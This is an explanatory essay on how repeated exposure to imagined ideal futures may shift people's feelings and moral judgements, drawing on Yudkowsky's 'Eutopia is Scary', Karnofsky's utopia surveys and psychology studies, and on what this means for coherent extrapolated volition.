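# How getting used to an imagined future changes what people want, and what this means for extrapolating human values

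## What happens when a person gets used to an imagined future?

Someone who first reacts with disgust or alarm to a description of an ideal society may come to like that society after thinking about it for a while, sometimes quickly and without learning anything new. *Desensitisation*, the weakening of an emotional reaction through repeated or prolonged exposure to its cause, probably contributes to this change.

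This matters to AI research because some proposals would have a powerful AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected more, instead of on what they want today. To reflect on a future, a person has to spend time imagining it, and that is a form of exposure. So the procedure for finding out what people want might change what they want. Direct evidence about idealised futures is scarce, so this section starts with one man's account of what happened to him.

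### A world built to offend its author

In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines Benjamin Franklin dropped into the early twenty-first century. Yudkowsky thinks Franklin would probably agree that life had improved but would also find our world disgusting and frightening. He thinks a future that goes well should seem the same way to people alive now, because it is better and not because it has a hidden flaw. He calls such a future a *eutopia*, meaning one that really is good, whether or not it looks good to people today. He finds literary utopias dull by comparison because their authors try to make them comforting and safe.

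Yudkowsky wanted to write a story set in a eutopia, but he was wary of indulging himself by inventing a world that suited him. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended his own sensibilities, he added it, though he never made the world worse on purpose. In one such addition, there are no textbooks, and talking about science in public is bad manners, for the same reason that people don't tell a friend how a film ends. This really offended Yudkowsky because he loved the idea of science as the public knowledge of humankind.

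When he put the offensive ideas together, he imagined the result working better than anything he had seriously proposed. It also attracted him so strongly that he needed "a serious effort to prevent my soul from getting sucked out". He began to think that getting rid of textbooks might be a good idea, because they take the fun out of science. Personal competition started to seem like a legitimate motive, though he would earlier have called it a zero-sum game and found it morally appalling. He then began to doubt peace, democracy and market economies, but broke off mid-sentence. He even grew suspicious of his older, gentler vision of the future. Perhaps it had appealed to him only because it was good news for a person in constant danger of death or injury, and would be a poor fit for someone less frightened.

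He concluded only that he was "leaning in favor of a loud and scary Future", so long as no one in it dies permanently. He warned that nobody can design a good future by asking what would scare them, because the vast majority of possible changes lead towards disorder and very few discomforts come from things getting better. He called the inference from "this shocks you" to "this is right" one of the most annoying of all non sequiturs. He also suspected that people do better not to picture their ideal future in much detail, and that the danger is greatest when a world fits one person too well. He had not seen the published futures of Iain M. Banks or John C. Wright have the same pull on anyone. When he wrote this, he was still debating whether he dared to publish a full story set in his own imagined future.

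Readers of LessWrong, the discussion site that hosts the essay, later questioned the Franklin argument in a follow-up thread, *[SEQ RERUN] Eutopia is Scary* (2013). One reader imagined moving a freezing peasant from the Europe of 1000 AD back a thousand years to Rome and its public baths. The peasant's life would improve and the worship of many gods would horrify him, even though he had moved into the past. The same reader thought that Thomas Carlyle, the Victorian essayist, would find the present horrifying and say that he had told us so. Another wanted words like "right" to carry a subscript showing whose standard was being used. As a rule of thumb, I think a visitor's horror is a sign that a society is very different from his own, but not of whether it is better or worse.

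Yudkowsky's account is limited evidence about exposure. It is one person's report on himself, and he was inventing a world, which meant looking for ways each idea might work. He also let in only ideas that he already thought arguably good. Some of the shift could therefore be ordinary persuasion, in which he talked himself into the ideas. His wording is tentative too. He "started thinking" and "began to worry", but he does not report a settled change of mind. When he tried the exercise again, he could not come up with a new world that shocked him as much. He guessed that the trick works only once, or needs a longer wait, or that he had grown too old for it. Either desensitisation or running out of ideas would explain that failure.

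A second case comes from the comments on *Eutopia is Scary*. One reader guessed that the future might abolish sexual fidelity, and wrote that waking from cryonic suspension to find polyamory the norm would be disgusting and frightening. Less than two years later, the same reader preferred polyamory, because jealousy no longer seemed a motive worth endorsing and polyamorous relationships looked better engineered. The reader admitted that this explanation might be self-congratulatory and did not promise that the new view would last. The case is a poor test of exposure alone, because the reader had also learned a good deal from watching such relationships and entering into them.

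The evidence for the initial dislike is somewhat broader. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky reports that he surveyed several hundred people about a range of utopias, some from existing writings and some of his own, and that none averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. The highest-rated utopia offered wealth and personal freedom and left daily life mostly unspecified. Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. He suggests that people like to improve things a step at a time, and that a world too many steps away is hard to picture or feel comfortable with. In a sequel, *Visualizing Utopia*, he describes futures ranging from conservative ones, which stay close to the present and aren't very inspiring, to radical ones, which sound more perfect and more frightening.

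If unfamiliarity is part of the problem, getting used to an imagined future should remove part of it. Karnofsky's ratings don't test this inference, because they measure how people responded to descriptions, and the same people might have answered differently after living with those descriptions for a month.

### Why have an AI extrapolate values at all?

A *considered preference* is what a person wants after thinking the matter over, as opposed to a first reaction. *Value extrapolation* means working out what people would want if they knew more and could reflect better, so that an AI can act on that. The underlying idea is much older than AI. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered whether a person's future good might be whatever that person would now desire if they accurately foresaw where every available course would lead.

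The case for extrapolating people's values rests on the harm that literal obedience can do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and faces two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what he said without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *volition* is for box B, even while he asks for box A. A more powerful helper can do more harm this way, and Yudkowsky advises anyone who finds a genie to lock the bottle away unless the genie attends to volition as well as spoken wishes.

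Present wishes also can't answer every question. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and that someone asks him what the code of a safe AI should look like. Some of Fred's wishes are relevant. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system in them. But he would need years of education before he could specify the code, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would even recognise the man he would become.

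*Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal for doing this on behalf of everyone. An AI should do what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on. His formula starts with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and each part addresses a different shortcoming. Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's about the boxes. Thinking faster stands for thinking longer and better. With another week's thought, a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way and prefer it. Another condition in the formula is that we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred wants to kill a man called Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

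The AI should also predict what people would want if they had "grown up farther together", because people form their views in company, and a prediction of Fred alone in a padded cell would be a prediction of somebody else. The AI then acts where the predictions converge and where different people's wishes support one another. Where the course of humanity is still unpredictable, it should leave options open. Finally, the AI should extrapolate people's wishes, and interpret the result, in the way people would wish.

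Exposure can enter at several of these points. Thinking about a banana for an extra week is fairly harmless, but a person who spends that week thinking about a society without textbooks is imagining life in it, and Yudkowsky's own experience suggests that this may change their opinions. Growing up together does this on a larger scale, as people hear their friends discuss an idea until it no longer sounds odd.

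### One person, two judgements

Suppose a person thinks carefully about a possible future and rejects it. She then dwells on it by reading descriptions, picturing ordinary days there, and perhaps writing a story set in it. She learns no new facts, but when she thinks about that future again, as carefully as before, she accepts it. Which of her two judgements should an AI extrapolate from?

Each condition matters. If her response at time 1 was only a shudder, the AI would be weighing a first reaction against a considered preference, which is an easier choice. If she had learned something in between, she would be like Fred after he looked inside the boxes. If her acceptance faded by the following week, the AI could hardly base anything on it. Shifts in preference do sometimes fade like this. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences in a job-choice task shifted to support the decision they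 were reaching, then returned to baseline after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. The task involved neither exposure nor ideal futures.

Real cases will rarely be this clear-cut. While picturing a day in F, the person may notice an argument she had missed or get a sense of what living there would feel like, and it isn't clear whether either counts as a new fact.

The story of the boxes gives less guidance here than it seems to, because Fred wanted a diamond from the start. If he learned that box A is empty, he would concede that his request was wrong by a standard he already held. The person who rejects F at time 1 has made no such mistake. If she learned that she would like F after a month of thinking about it, she could reply that this is exactly what worries her.

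One possible answer is to trust the first judgement, because she made it before F could affect her. Yudkowsky gives similar advice about friends. He holds that a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, and that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He does not extend this rule to genies, because a genie that obeys an unwise order can kill. The larger difficulty is that time 1 is not a neutral starting point. By then she has had a lifetime of exposure to the present, which may be why it looks normal to her. Always trusting the first judgement would have let Franklin's contemporaries veto much of the modern world.

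The AI could instead go by the second judgement. At time 2 the person remembers her old objections, has spent longer on the question, and no longer finds them decisive. One commenter on *Eutopia is Scary* argued roughly this way, telling Yudkowsky that the surprising appeal of his invented world was evidence against the sensibilities it had violated. But the same reasoning would vindicate any future that people can get used to, which may include bad ones. A future can also be a mistake without being horrible. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a view on which only a narrow range of futures achieve most of what is possible, while many that look fantastically advanced and full of things people care about fall far short. If that view is correct, a growing fondness for F is weak evidence that F is in the narrow range. Stopping at time 2 is also arbitrary, since another month might change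 her mind again.

A third possibility is to use neither judgement, on the ground that a preference which changes without new information was never firm enough to act on. The AI would then treat the person as having no settled view of F and keep the option open. This is cautious, and it fits CEV, which favours waiting where predictions diverge. But if most of our judgements about unfamiliar futures change in this way, the AI will have very little left to extrapolate from. People will also have to live with whatever happens while it waits.

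The remaining option is a rule for choosing between the judgements case by case. The AI might accept a change if it came about in a way the person approves of, or give more weight to whichever judgement holds up under further questioning. It might also ask her at time 1 how much influence she wants the coming exposure to have. Any such rule needs a justification, and under CEV that justification is supposed to come from people's own wishes about how the AI should extrapolate. But exposure may change those wishes too. For example, at time 1 she may want the AI to disregard whatever a month with F does to her, but be glad at time 2 that it didn't.

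## How does repeated exposure change a reaction, and how quickly?

The person who rejected the future F at time 1 and accepted it at time 2 had learned no new facts in between. Psychologists have studied at least four processes that could contribute to a change like hers. In *habituation*, a response weakens because whatever triggers it is repeated. In *extinction*, a learned fear fades as the person finds that the thing they fear no longer leads to harm. The *mere-exposure effect* makes people like things more as those things become familiar, and *hedonic adaptation* brings people's happiness back towards its usual level after their lives get better or worse.

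Most of the evidence concerns things like lights, spiders, corpses, nonsense words and divorces. Applying it to an imagined society is a guess, though a reasonable one, because picturing a society again and again is also a repeated experience.

### Habituation and sensitisation

Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, define habituation as a progressive decline in the response to a repeated stimulus that tired senses or muscles can't explain. Someone who moves in beside a railway soon stops looking up at the trains, although she can still hear them. The standard description comes from Rankin, Abrams and colleagues (2008), in *Habituation Revisited*, who revised a list that was almost forty years old and added a tenth characteristic:

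1. The response falls as the stimulus repeats, until it levels off.
2. If the stimulus stops for a while, the response recovers at least partly.
3. After several rounds of repetition and recovery, the response falls faster or further.
4. More frequent stimulation makes the response fall faster or further, and also makes it recover sooner.
5. Weaker stimuli produce faster or deeper habituation, and very intense ones may produce no visible decline.
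6. Repetition can still have effects after the response has levelled off, such as delaying its recovery.
7. The decline is partly specific to the stimulus, so a different one of the same general type can still get a response.
8. A different stimulus can bring back the response to the original one. Psychologists call this *dishabituation*.
9. Dishabituation gets weaker as the interrupting stimulus repeats.
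10. Some effects of repetition last for hours, days or weeks.

Recovery and dishabituation show that a habituated response is still available. Texas Wesleyan University's *Unlearned Adaptive Behaviors*, a textbook chapter, describes a person who has stopped startling at someone's repeated sneezes. After a door slams, the next sneeze makes him jump again. Dissegna and colleagues review evidence that habituation is sometimes specific to the place where it happened, which suggests that it involves more than tuning out a stimulus.

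Repetition can also make a response stronger, which is called *sensitisation*. According to Groves and Thompson's dual-process theory, habituation and sensitisation happen at the same time, and an observer sees only their sum. Lecture slides from Florida State University illustrate this with electrical stimulation at 7, 25 and 45 volts. Strong stimulation appears to produce less habituation because, according to the theory, it produces more sensitisation, which hides the habituation. If imagined futures work the same way, a mildly unsettling one should lose its effect fairly soon, while a horrifying one might become more horrifying for a while.

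Responses to pleasant things habituate too. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments in which animals worked to switch on a light and put in less and less effort as the session went on. Fullness might explain this decline if the reward were food, but it can't explain it for light. Lloyd and colleagues think food and water lose their effect slowly, while most everyday rewards, such as smiles and praise, lose it quickly.

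Human evidence on disgust is closer to the case of an unsettling future. Rozin (2008), in *Hedonic “adaptation”*, gave questionnaires to first-year medical students a few days before they began dissecting a corpse and again within a few days of finishing, two to three months later. He could match 47 pairs of answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the students' average discomfort at the thought of touching a preserved body fell from 32 to 16. Their discomfort at touching a body that was still warm rose from 44 to 49, but this change was not statistically significant. Disgust at death and at injuries to the body declined overall, while disgust at food, sex and contact with strangers stayed about the same.

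Rozin did not compare these students with students who did no dissection, but a general change, such as growing older, would not easily explain why only the preserved bodies bothered them less. If reactions to imagined societies are equally specific, a person who gets used to one strange feature of F may still recoil from another.

*Long-term disgust habituation with limited generalisation in care home workers* (Edgar, Chan and colleagues, 2024) measured behaviour as well as answers to questions. The researchers showed 32 care-home assistants and 50 people from the general population pairs of pictures, one disgusting and one neutral. The screen was blurred except around the mouse cursor, so the researchers could record how long each person chose to look at each picture. People from the general population avoided the disgusting pictures, and did so more as the pictures repeated. The care workers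 did not avoid them, even when the pictures showed things they would not encounter at work.

Assistants who had spent longer in the job also reported less disgust at sources of infection, which suggests that the work had changed them. But easily disgusted people may simply leave early, and Edgar and colleagues call their evidence for habituation preliminary. The care workers were just as sensitive as everyone else to sexual and moral disgust. That matters because objections to imagined societies are more often about how people treat one another than about bodily fluids.

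### Extinction of fear and disgust

In a typical laboratory experiment on fear, a rat hears a tone and then gets a shock, until the tone alone frightens it. The experimenter then plays the tone many times without the shock, and the fear declines, which is called extinction. Pavlov suggested that extinction leaves the original memory in place and adds a new one, as *Modulation of Fear Extinction by Stress, Stress Hormones and Estradiol* explains. The rat learns that the tone now predicts no shock, and this new association inhibits the fear. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* describes the tone as ambiguous after extinction. It now has two possible meanings, and the rat relies on its surroundings to tell which one applies.

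The main reason to believe this is that extinguished fear can return without any new pairing of the tone and the shock. Sometimes it returns simply because time has passed, which psychologists call *spontaneous recovery*. In the rat experiment in *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, researchers gave frightened rats a single 30-minute extinction session, then tested them the next day and again between 7 and 28 days later. They concluded that extinction had suppressed the fear only temporarily.

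Fear can also return when the animal hears the tone somewhere other than where extinction took place, which is called *renewal*. This happens in the place where the animal first learned the fear, but it can also happen somewhere new, because the memory of danger tends to determine the animal's response when the surroundings give no clear sign of safety. A shock without the tone can also bring the fear back, which is called *reinstatement*.

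Exposure therapy applies the same principle to people. A person with a phobia faces the thing she fears, usually gradually, and finds that nothing terrible happens. Habituation may also contribute. (The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a related procedure, repeated and vivid exposure to the facts, as a test of whether a desire is rational.) The therapy can work within an afternoon. *Single-Session Therapy by Appointment for the Treatment of Anxiety Disorders* reviews six studies of adults with specific phobias, each with 28 to 55 participants. The researchers compared one three-hour session with four or five sessions totaling five to eight hours. People who had the single session improved significantly in all six studies, five of which followed participants for a year.

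In *One session treatment (OST) is equivalent to multi‐session cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT)*, Wright, Tindall and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion for children from a national randomised trial. Rozin cites an experiment in which just 30 minutes of gradual exposure to a live spider reduced people's disgust at spiders, but not their disgust at contaminated food.

So the speed of the change Yudkowsky reports in himself is not strange. But a phobia is an unusually favourable case for fast change. People who seek treatment generally want to lose the fear, and many already believe it is exaggerated. They also get evidence from being in a room with a real spider, because they can see that it doesn't hurt them. Imagining a society provides no such evidence, because the society will go as well or as badly as the person imagines.

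Disgust seems harder to reduce than fear. According to *Optimising Extinction of Conditioned Disgust*, real-life exposure reduces disgust more slowly than fear, and disgust acquired in the laboratory is fairly resistant to extinction. In eye-tracking experiments that Edgar and colleagues describe, people looked away from something disgusting as much on the last of 24 trials as on the first, about five minutes earlier. Paying them to look straight at it for a while made no difference. Avoidance of frightening pictures faded readily.

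The evidence on whether disgust is harder to extinguish than fear is mixed. In *Is Acquired Disgust More Difficult to Extinguish Than Acquired Fear?*, people's ratings of disgusting, frightening and neutral images no longer differed after extinction training. One measure of brain activity suggested that fear was more persistent than disgust.

People's reports of their disgust are also easy to influence. Edgar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a placebo changed reported disgust by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect, but changed where people looked by only 0.44. They suspect that people who keep rating the same disgusting pictures guess that the researchers expect the ratings to fall. Someone who has spent a month dwelling on F at someone else's request could easily make the same guess.

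If an imagined future provokes both fear and disgust, the two reactions may fade at different rates. After an afternoon, a person might no longer fear it but still be disgusted by it. An AI that asked her then what she wanted would get a different answer from the one she would give a few months later.

### The mere-exposure effect

Habituation and extinction can explain how a person stops minding something, but not how she comes to like it. Zajonc (1965), in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated contact with a thing is enough to improve a person's attitude to it. By "mere" exposure he meant only that the person can perceive the thing. He developed the case in a 1968 monograph with the same title. Part of his evidence was that pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones; "better" occurs five times as often as "worse". But people may simply talk more about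 what they like, so to test whether frequency causes liking, Zajonc also ran experiments in which he controlled how often people saw nonsense words and symbols. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, people saw each item 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, and liking rose most steeply over the first few exposures.

In a more recent experiment, described in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) showed 100 people Chinese characters, Turkish words and pieces of an abstract painting for one second at a time. Participants then rated how much they liked each item, from −3 to 3. Items they had never seen averaged −0.28, items seen three times averaged 0.05, and items seen nine times averaged 0.30. Nine seconds of exposure therefore raised the average rating by a little over half a point. The items meant almost nothing to the participants, though, so they had little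 reason to hold on to their first opinions.

Liking rises with repeated exposure and then falls, in an inverted U, according to *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017), which combined 268 curves from 81 articles. The turning point depends on what people are looking at. According to *Headlines win elections*, about 10 presentations tend to produce a reliable effect, but for some kinds of stimulus the effect reverses, especially at 30 or more. We can't tell from these numbers how many evenings of thinking about a society would be too many, because a presentation in these experiments may last only a second.

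The type of attention may matter as much as the amount. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner played music to people who were concentrating on it or busy with something else. Those who heard it in the background liked it more the more often they had heard it. Those who concentrated on the most realistic music liked it more at first and then less. Montoya and colleagues did not find this rise and fall for sounds in general, so it may not hold for all listening. Reflecting on a possible future is much more like concentrating on music than hearing it in the background. But concentration doesn't always reduce liking. In the six experiments in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, people's liking for letters, non-words and abstract images grew more when they mentally rehearsed them. Breaks between repetitions also seem to help. In *When twice is better than once*, repetition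 increased liking when other items came in between, but not when an item appeared twice in a row.

The effect also depends on what else people see. Mrkva and Van Boven report that Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis, covering the two decades after Zajonc's monograph, found a moderate effect when a presentation mixed many items and no significant effect when people saw one item alone. They think this is because exposure works largely by making an item stand out from its competitors. In one of their experiments, people saw some items nine times and liked them more when the other items had appeared less often than when the others had appeared more often. The total number of exposures had no significant effect of its own. If the same holds for futures, a person who spends a month on F and an hour on each alternative may come to favour F partly because of how she divided her time.

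Mere exposure works best on things people don't already dislike, which is the largest difficulty for someone who starts out repelled. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Neutral and mildly pleasant odours became more pleasant, but unpleasant ones stayed as unpleasant as before. A conference poster by Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran (2019), *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli*, reports preliminary results in which exposure made people like negative stimuli even less.

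Mrkva and Van Boven have an explanation for this pattern. In their experiments, exposure made people like things more, but it also made their opinions more extreme and their emotional reactions more intense. Both effects raise the rating of a pleasant item, but they work against each other when the item is unpleasant. Exposure doesn't always increase liking, however. The Psychologist reported that one team followed the usual procedure with photographs of faces and found substantial evidence that repetition did not affect liking.

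Mere exposure alone is therefore a poor explanation of how someone goes from disgust to attraction. Habituation or extinction might first bring the reaction to F close to neutral, and mere exposure might then make F appealing, but none of these experiments tests that sequence. Yudkowsky also had reasons for his change of heart, which mere exposure would not have given him.

### Hedonic adaptation

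Hedonic adaptation concerns how happy people are with their lives, while the other three processes concern reactions to a particular thing. Early researchers compared it to a treadmill because people seemed to return to a personal set point whatever happened to them. According to *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*, some concluded that the return was quick, complete and inevitable. Later studies that followed the same people for years did not support this conclusion.

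How long adaptation takes depends on the event. According to *Understanding Long-Term Trajectories in Web-Based Happiness Interventions*, changes in happiness after a new job, a birth or a divorce usually disappear within a few months or a year. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes findings by Diener and colleagues that people did not fully adapt to unemployment or severe disability even after many years. The evidence on marriage is mixed. Diener and colleagues reported complete adaptation, but *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites other work in which marriage had a lasting effect.

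Some of the apparent adaptation may come from changes in how people use the scales. A person who rates her life at 7 out of 10 before an illness and again two years later may have recovered, or she may have lowered her idea of what a 7 is. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* tests this with plots of people's life satisfaction over ten years. Of 1,127 people whose satisfaction had changed enough to count, only 147 fitted even a loose definition of having adapted. Similarly, if someone rates F 2 out of 5 in January and 4 in February, she may have come to like it, or she may have started comparing it with other imagined futures instead of with her own life.

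Hedonic adaptation happens when people live through a change rather than just imagine it, so it matters for extrapolation mainly when an AI predicts how people would feel after settling into a future. The AI might predict that people would be about as happy as they are now in many futures, including some they now dread and some they now long for.

### When pleasant things become dull

Getting used to something can reduce its appeal as well as its horror, and the appeal may fade faster. *Moderators of wellbeing interventions* notes evidence that people adapt more quickly to good changes than to bad ones. The animals that lost interest in the light and the listeners who tired of the music fit the same pattern. Lloyd and colleagues also cite a review of experiments in which praise during a task improved performance less for people the experimenter had already praised beforehand than for others.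 The experiments can't show whether these people had got used to praise or had already had as much as they needed.

People may also grow bored with a good future, and this risk for extrapolation is easier to overlook than the risk of their getting used to something awful. If a person reflected on a delightful future until it bored her, an AI that used only her final reaction would rate that future lower, although nothing about it had changed. If her reactions to distressing and delightful futures both moved towards neutral, long reflection would leave her caring less about which one she got. But Mrkva and Van Boven found that short exposures made opinions more extreme. We can't tell from experiments with one-second images which effect would be stronger over months of thinking about a society.

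### Replaced or only muted?

If extinction is a good guide, the person who accepts F at time 2 may still have her old dislike of it, suppressed by something newer. The dislike might then return after a few months in which she doesn't think about F, or when she considers F in a different setting, such as among friends who have never heard of it. It might also return after a bad experience that resembles something in F. If her old preference has really been replaced, she should still accept F in all three cases.

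An AI could use these as tests, but they are more informative when the dislike returns than when it doesn't. A dislike that returns without any new reason probably survived in part, but when it stays away, perhaps nobody has tried the right trigger. *The effect of positive mood induction on reducing reinstatement fear* notes that fear returns in a number of people after successful therapy. Those people could have looked completely cured when treatment ended.

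The comparison with extinction is also weaker than it looks. Laboratory fear begins with a shock, and extinction works because the shocks stop, but few people dislike an imagined society because something like it once hurt them. Habituation may be a better comparison, since it doesn't depend on earlier harm. Habituated responses also return, but some habituation lasts for weeks, and care workers may remain free of disgust for as long as they do the job. With mere exposure, a person gains a liking that could exist alongside her old dislike.

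Even if the old reaction clearly returned, an AI would not know from that alone which preference to act on. A woman whose spider phobia responded to treatment may flinch at a spider a year later and still be sure it is harmless. She would want an AI to ignore the flinch. A woman who has got used to working in a cruel institution may come back from a long holiday, be horrified by it again, and think she should never have lost that horror. To tell these cases apart, the AI would have to know what each woman believes about her reaction, as well as how strong it is.

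## Do considered judgements shift, or only feelings?

Most of the experiments described so far measured fear, disgust or liking. A considered preference is a judgement, and a judgement can stay the same while the feeling that went with it fades. A surgeon stops feeling queasy about cutting people open without starting to think that stabbing is acceptable. If exposure to the imagined future F changed only feelings, an AI could ignore how people feel about F and rely on their judgements of it.

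The evidence suggests moral judgements shift with exposure, but only slightly. People also reverse their moral judgements fairly often within a week or two, even when nobody has tried to change their minds, which makes any effect of exposure harder to detect. All this evidence comes from judgements about things like corporate misconduct and kidney transplants, so applying it to ideal futures takes some guesswork.

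### Repeated reports of wrongdoing

People judge a wrongdoing less harshly after reading about it several times. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants, covering wrongdoings that included sharing fake news, business misconduct and everyday offences. Participants rated an act as less unethical, and less deserving of punishment, if they had already seen a description of it. In two experiments that used news headlines, the difference was about 3 points on a 100-point scale, or a quarter of a standard deviation.

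In those experiments, only minutes separated the readings from each other and from the rating. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested whether the effect also occurs in ordinary life. They texted 607 American adults five headlines a day for 15 days. The headlines being tested were false and described corporate wrongdoing, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby, while true headlines served as filler. On the sixteenth day, participants rated eight headlines they had received and eight they had never seen.

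Participants rated the new headlines 80.85 out of 100 for unethicality on average, and the repeated ones 79.40. After allowing for differences between people and between headlines, Pillai and colleagues estimated that repetition lowered ratings by 1.43 points, or 0.12 of a standard deviation, about half the size of the effect in the laboratory. Few participants guessed the study's purpose. Three mentioned a link between seeing the headlines and judging them morally, and another 14 mentioned desensitisation or changes in feeling.

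More repetition had more effect, but each additional view added less. Participants saw the repeated headlines 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, counting the final survey, and each doubling lowered the rating by a little over half a point. At that rate, the number of views would have to double more than fifty times before the average rating reached the middle of the scale. Nobody knows whether the pattern continues that far, but these results give no reason to think that repetition alone makes people approve of what they used to condemn.

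Participants felt less angry about wrongdoings they had read about before, and the less angry they felt, the less unethical they found the act. In the statistical analysis, reduced anger accounted for about 1 point of the 1.43-point drop in condemnation, and the wrongdoing seeming less unusual accounted for a smaller part. Pillai and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis can't prove that the loss of anger caused the softer judgement.

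Repetition also made the false headlines more believable. Their average truth rating rose from about 47 to about 51 out of 100, although participants had received no evidence for them. This complicates the case of the person who changes her mind about F without learning any new facts, because her beliefs may still have changed. A description of F will contain claims, for example that people there are happy or that nobody misses having textbooks. If she reads it every evening for a month, she may come to believe those claims more firmly and accept F partly for that reason.

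### Does reasoning protect a judgement?

Participants in these experiments typed a number beside a headline, which is closer to a first reaction than to a considered preference. The distinction seems to matter, because the repetition effect disappeared when Effron told participants to base their moral judgements on reason and not on emotion.

That is encouraging for value extrapolation. If an AI predicted what people would think of F when reasoning about it, rather than how they would feel about it, desensitisation might not affect its prediction much. But most people already have a rule that covers slapping a baby, so they can work out that it is wrong without consulting their feelings. They have no such rule for a society in which discussing science in public is bad manners, so they have to weigh considerations against one another, and their feelings may affect how much each one seems to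 matter. Yudkowsky had plenty of reasons for warming to his invented world, but he still couldn't be sure what had changed his view of it.

Moral judgements also depend on what people infer from repetition. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, ran five preregistered experiments with 3,939 participants, who read about corporate wrongdoing repeatedly from different news outlets or individuals. They proposed that hearing about a wrongdoing from many sources dulls people's emotions but also leads them to infer that it is widely criticised, which can make it seem worse. In one experiment, they told participants that each repeated wrongdoing had drawn over a million negative reactions. Participants' feelings still weakened with repetition, but their condemnation did not.

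So people's feelings can change while their judgements stay the same, at least when the judgements have some other basis. This matters for the part of CEV that asks what people would want if they had "grown up farther together". Someone who gets used to F among friends who keep objecting to it may stop feeling horrified but still reject it. If her friends had stopped objecting too, she would lose both the horror and the objections that supported her original view.

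The effect has replicated several times. Brady and Effron's online supplement reports two further experiments with British participants, in which each repetition came from a different source. In one, with 1,003 people, repetition lowered unethicality ratings by 1.87 points (a standardised effect of 0.11). In the other, with 807, it lowered them by 3.09 points (0.15), and telling participants to imagine that their ratings would be public did not shrink the effect. However, Effron is an author of all these studies, and many of them use the same small set of headlines. Replications by an unconnected team, with other kinds of wrongdoing, would make the finding more secure.

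People may get used to their own wrongdoing as well. In an experiment Garrett and colleagues published in 2016, participants estimated how much money was in a jar of pennies, and in some conditions they could gain by giving a false estimate. According to *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a review article, participants became more dishonest over successive trials when dishonesty benefited them. Responses to it also weakened in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, and in the anterior insula. A larger fall in the amygdala's response from one trial to the next predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the trial after that.

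This parallel is suggestive, but the evidence is about conduct, not judgement. A participant could cheat more and more while still thinking that cheating was wrong. She may also have learned something new, that nothing bad happened to her when she lied. Brain scans can show that a response declined as dishonesty increased, but this does not show that the decline caused the increase.

### How often do people change their minds anyway?

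Suppose a person rejects F in January, spends a month imagining it, and accepts it in February. To attribute the change to the imagining, we would need to know how often people reverse such judgements without it.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, put the same six moral dilemmas to 288 people twice, six to eight days apart. Each dilemma asked whether someone should cause one death to save five lives, on a scale from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"). About half of the answers changed at least a little. On average, 14% of the answers moved from one side of the scale to the other, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points. The correlation between the first and second answers was 0.66, similar to what other researchers have found with other moral questionnaires.

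Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked these people back for a third session to find out whether they had simply reconsidered their answers, and 241 gave usable answers. Changes made for good reasons should mostly have lasted, but people who had changed an answer between the first two sessions were more likely to change it again. Only 16% said they had changed their mind about any dilemma through thinking or talking about it, and these people accounted for about one in six of the changes. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change their answers.

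The changes also didn't follow the pattern Mrkva and Van Boven found, in which short exposures made people's opinions more extreme. When an answer moved but stayed on the same side of the scale, it became more extreme only 45% of the time, which is about what chance would produce. Reading a dilemma twice in a week is very little exposure, though.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested judgements about kidney allocation with more repetitions. Participants saw pairs of imaginary patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many years of life they stood to gain and how long they had been waiting. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 choices in each. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different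 order.

The samples were small, with 19 usable participants in one study and 52 in the other. When nearly everyone agreed on the answer, individuals repeated their own answer about 99% of the time. On the choices that divided people, the average participant gave something other than their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer every time on all six choices.

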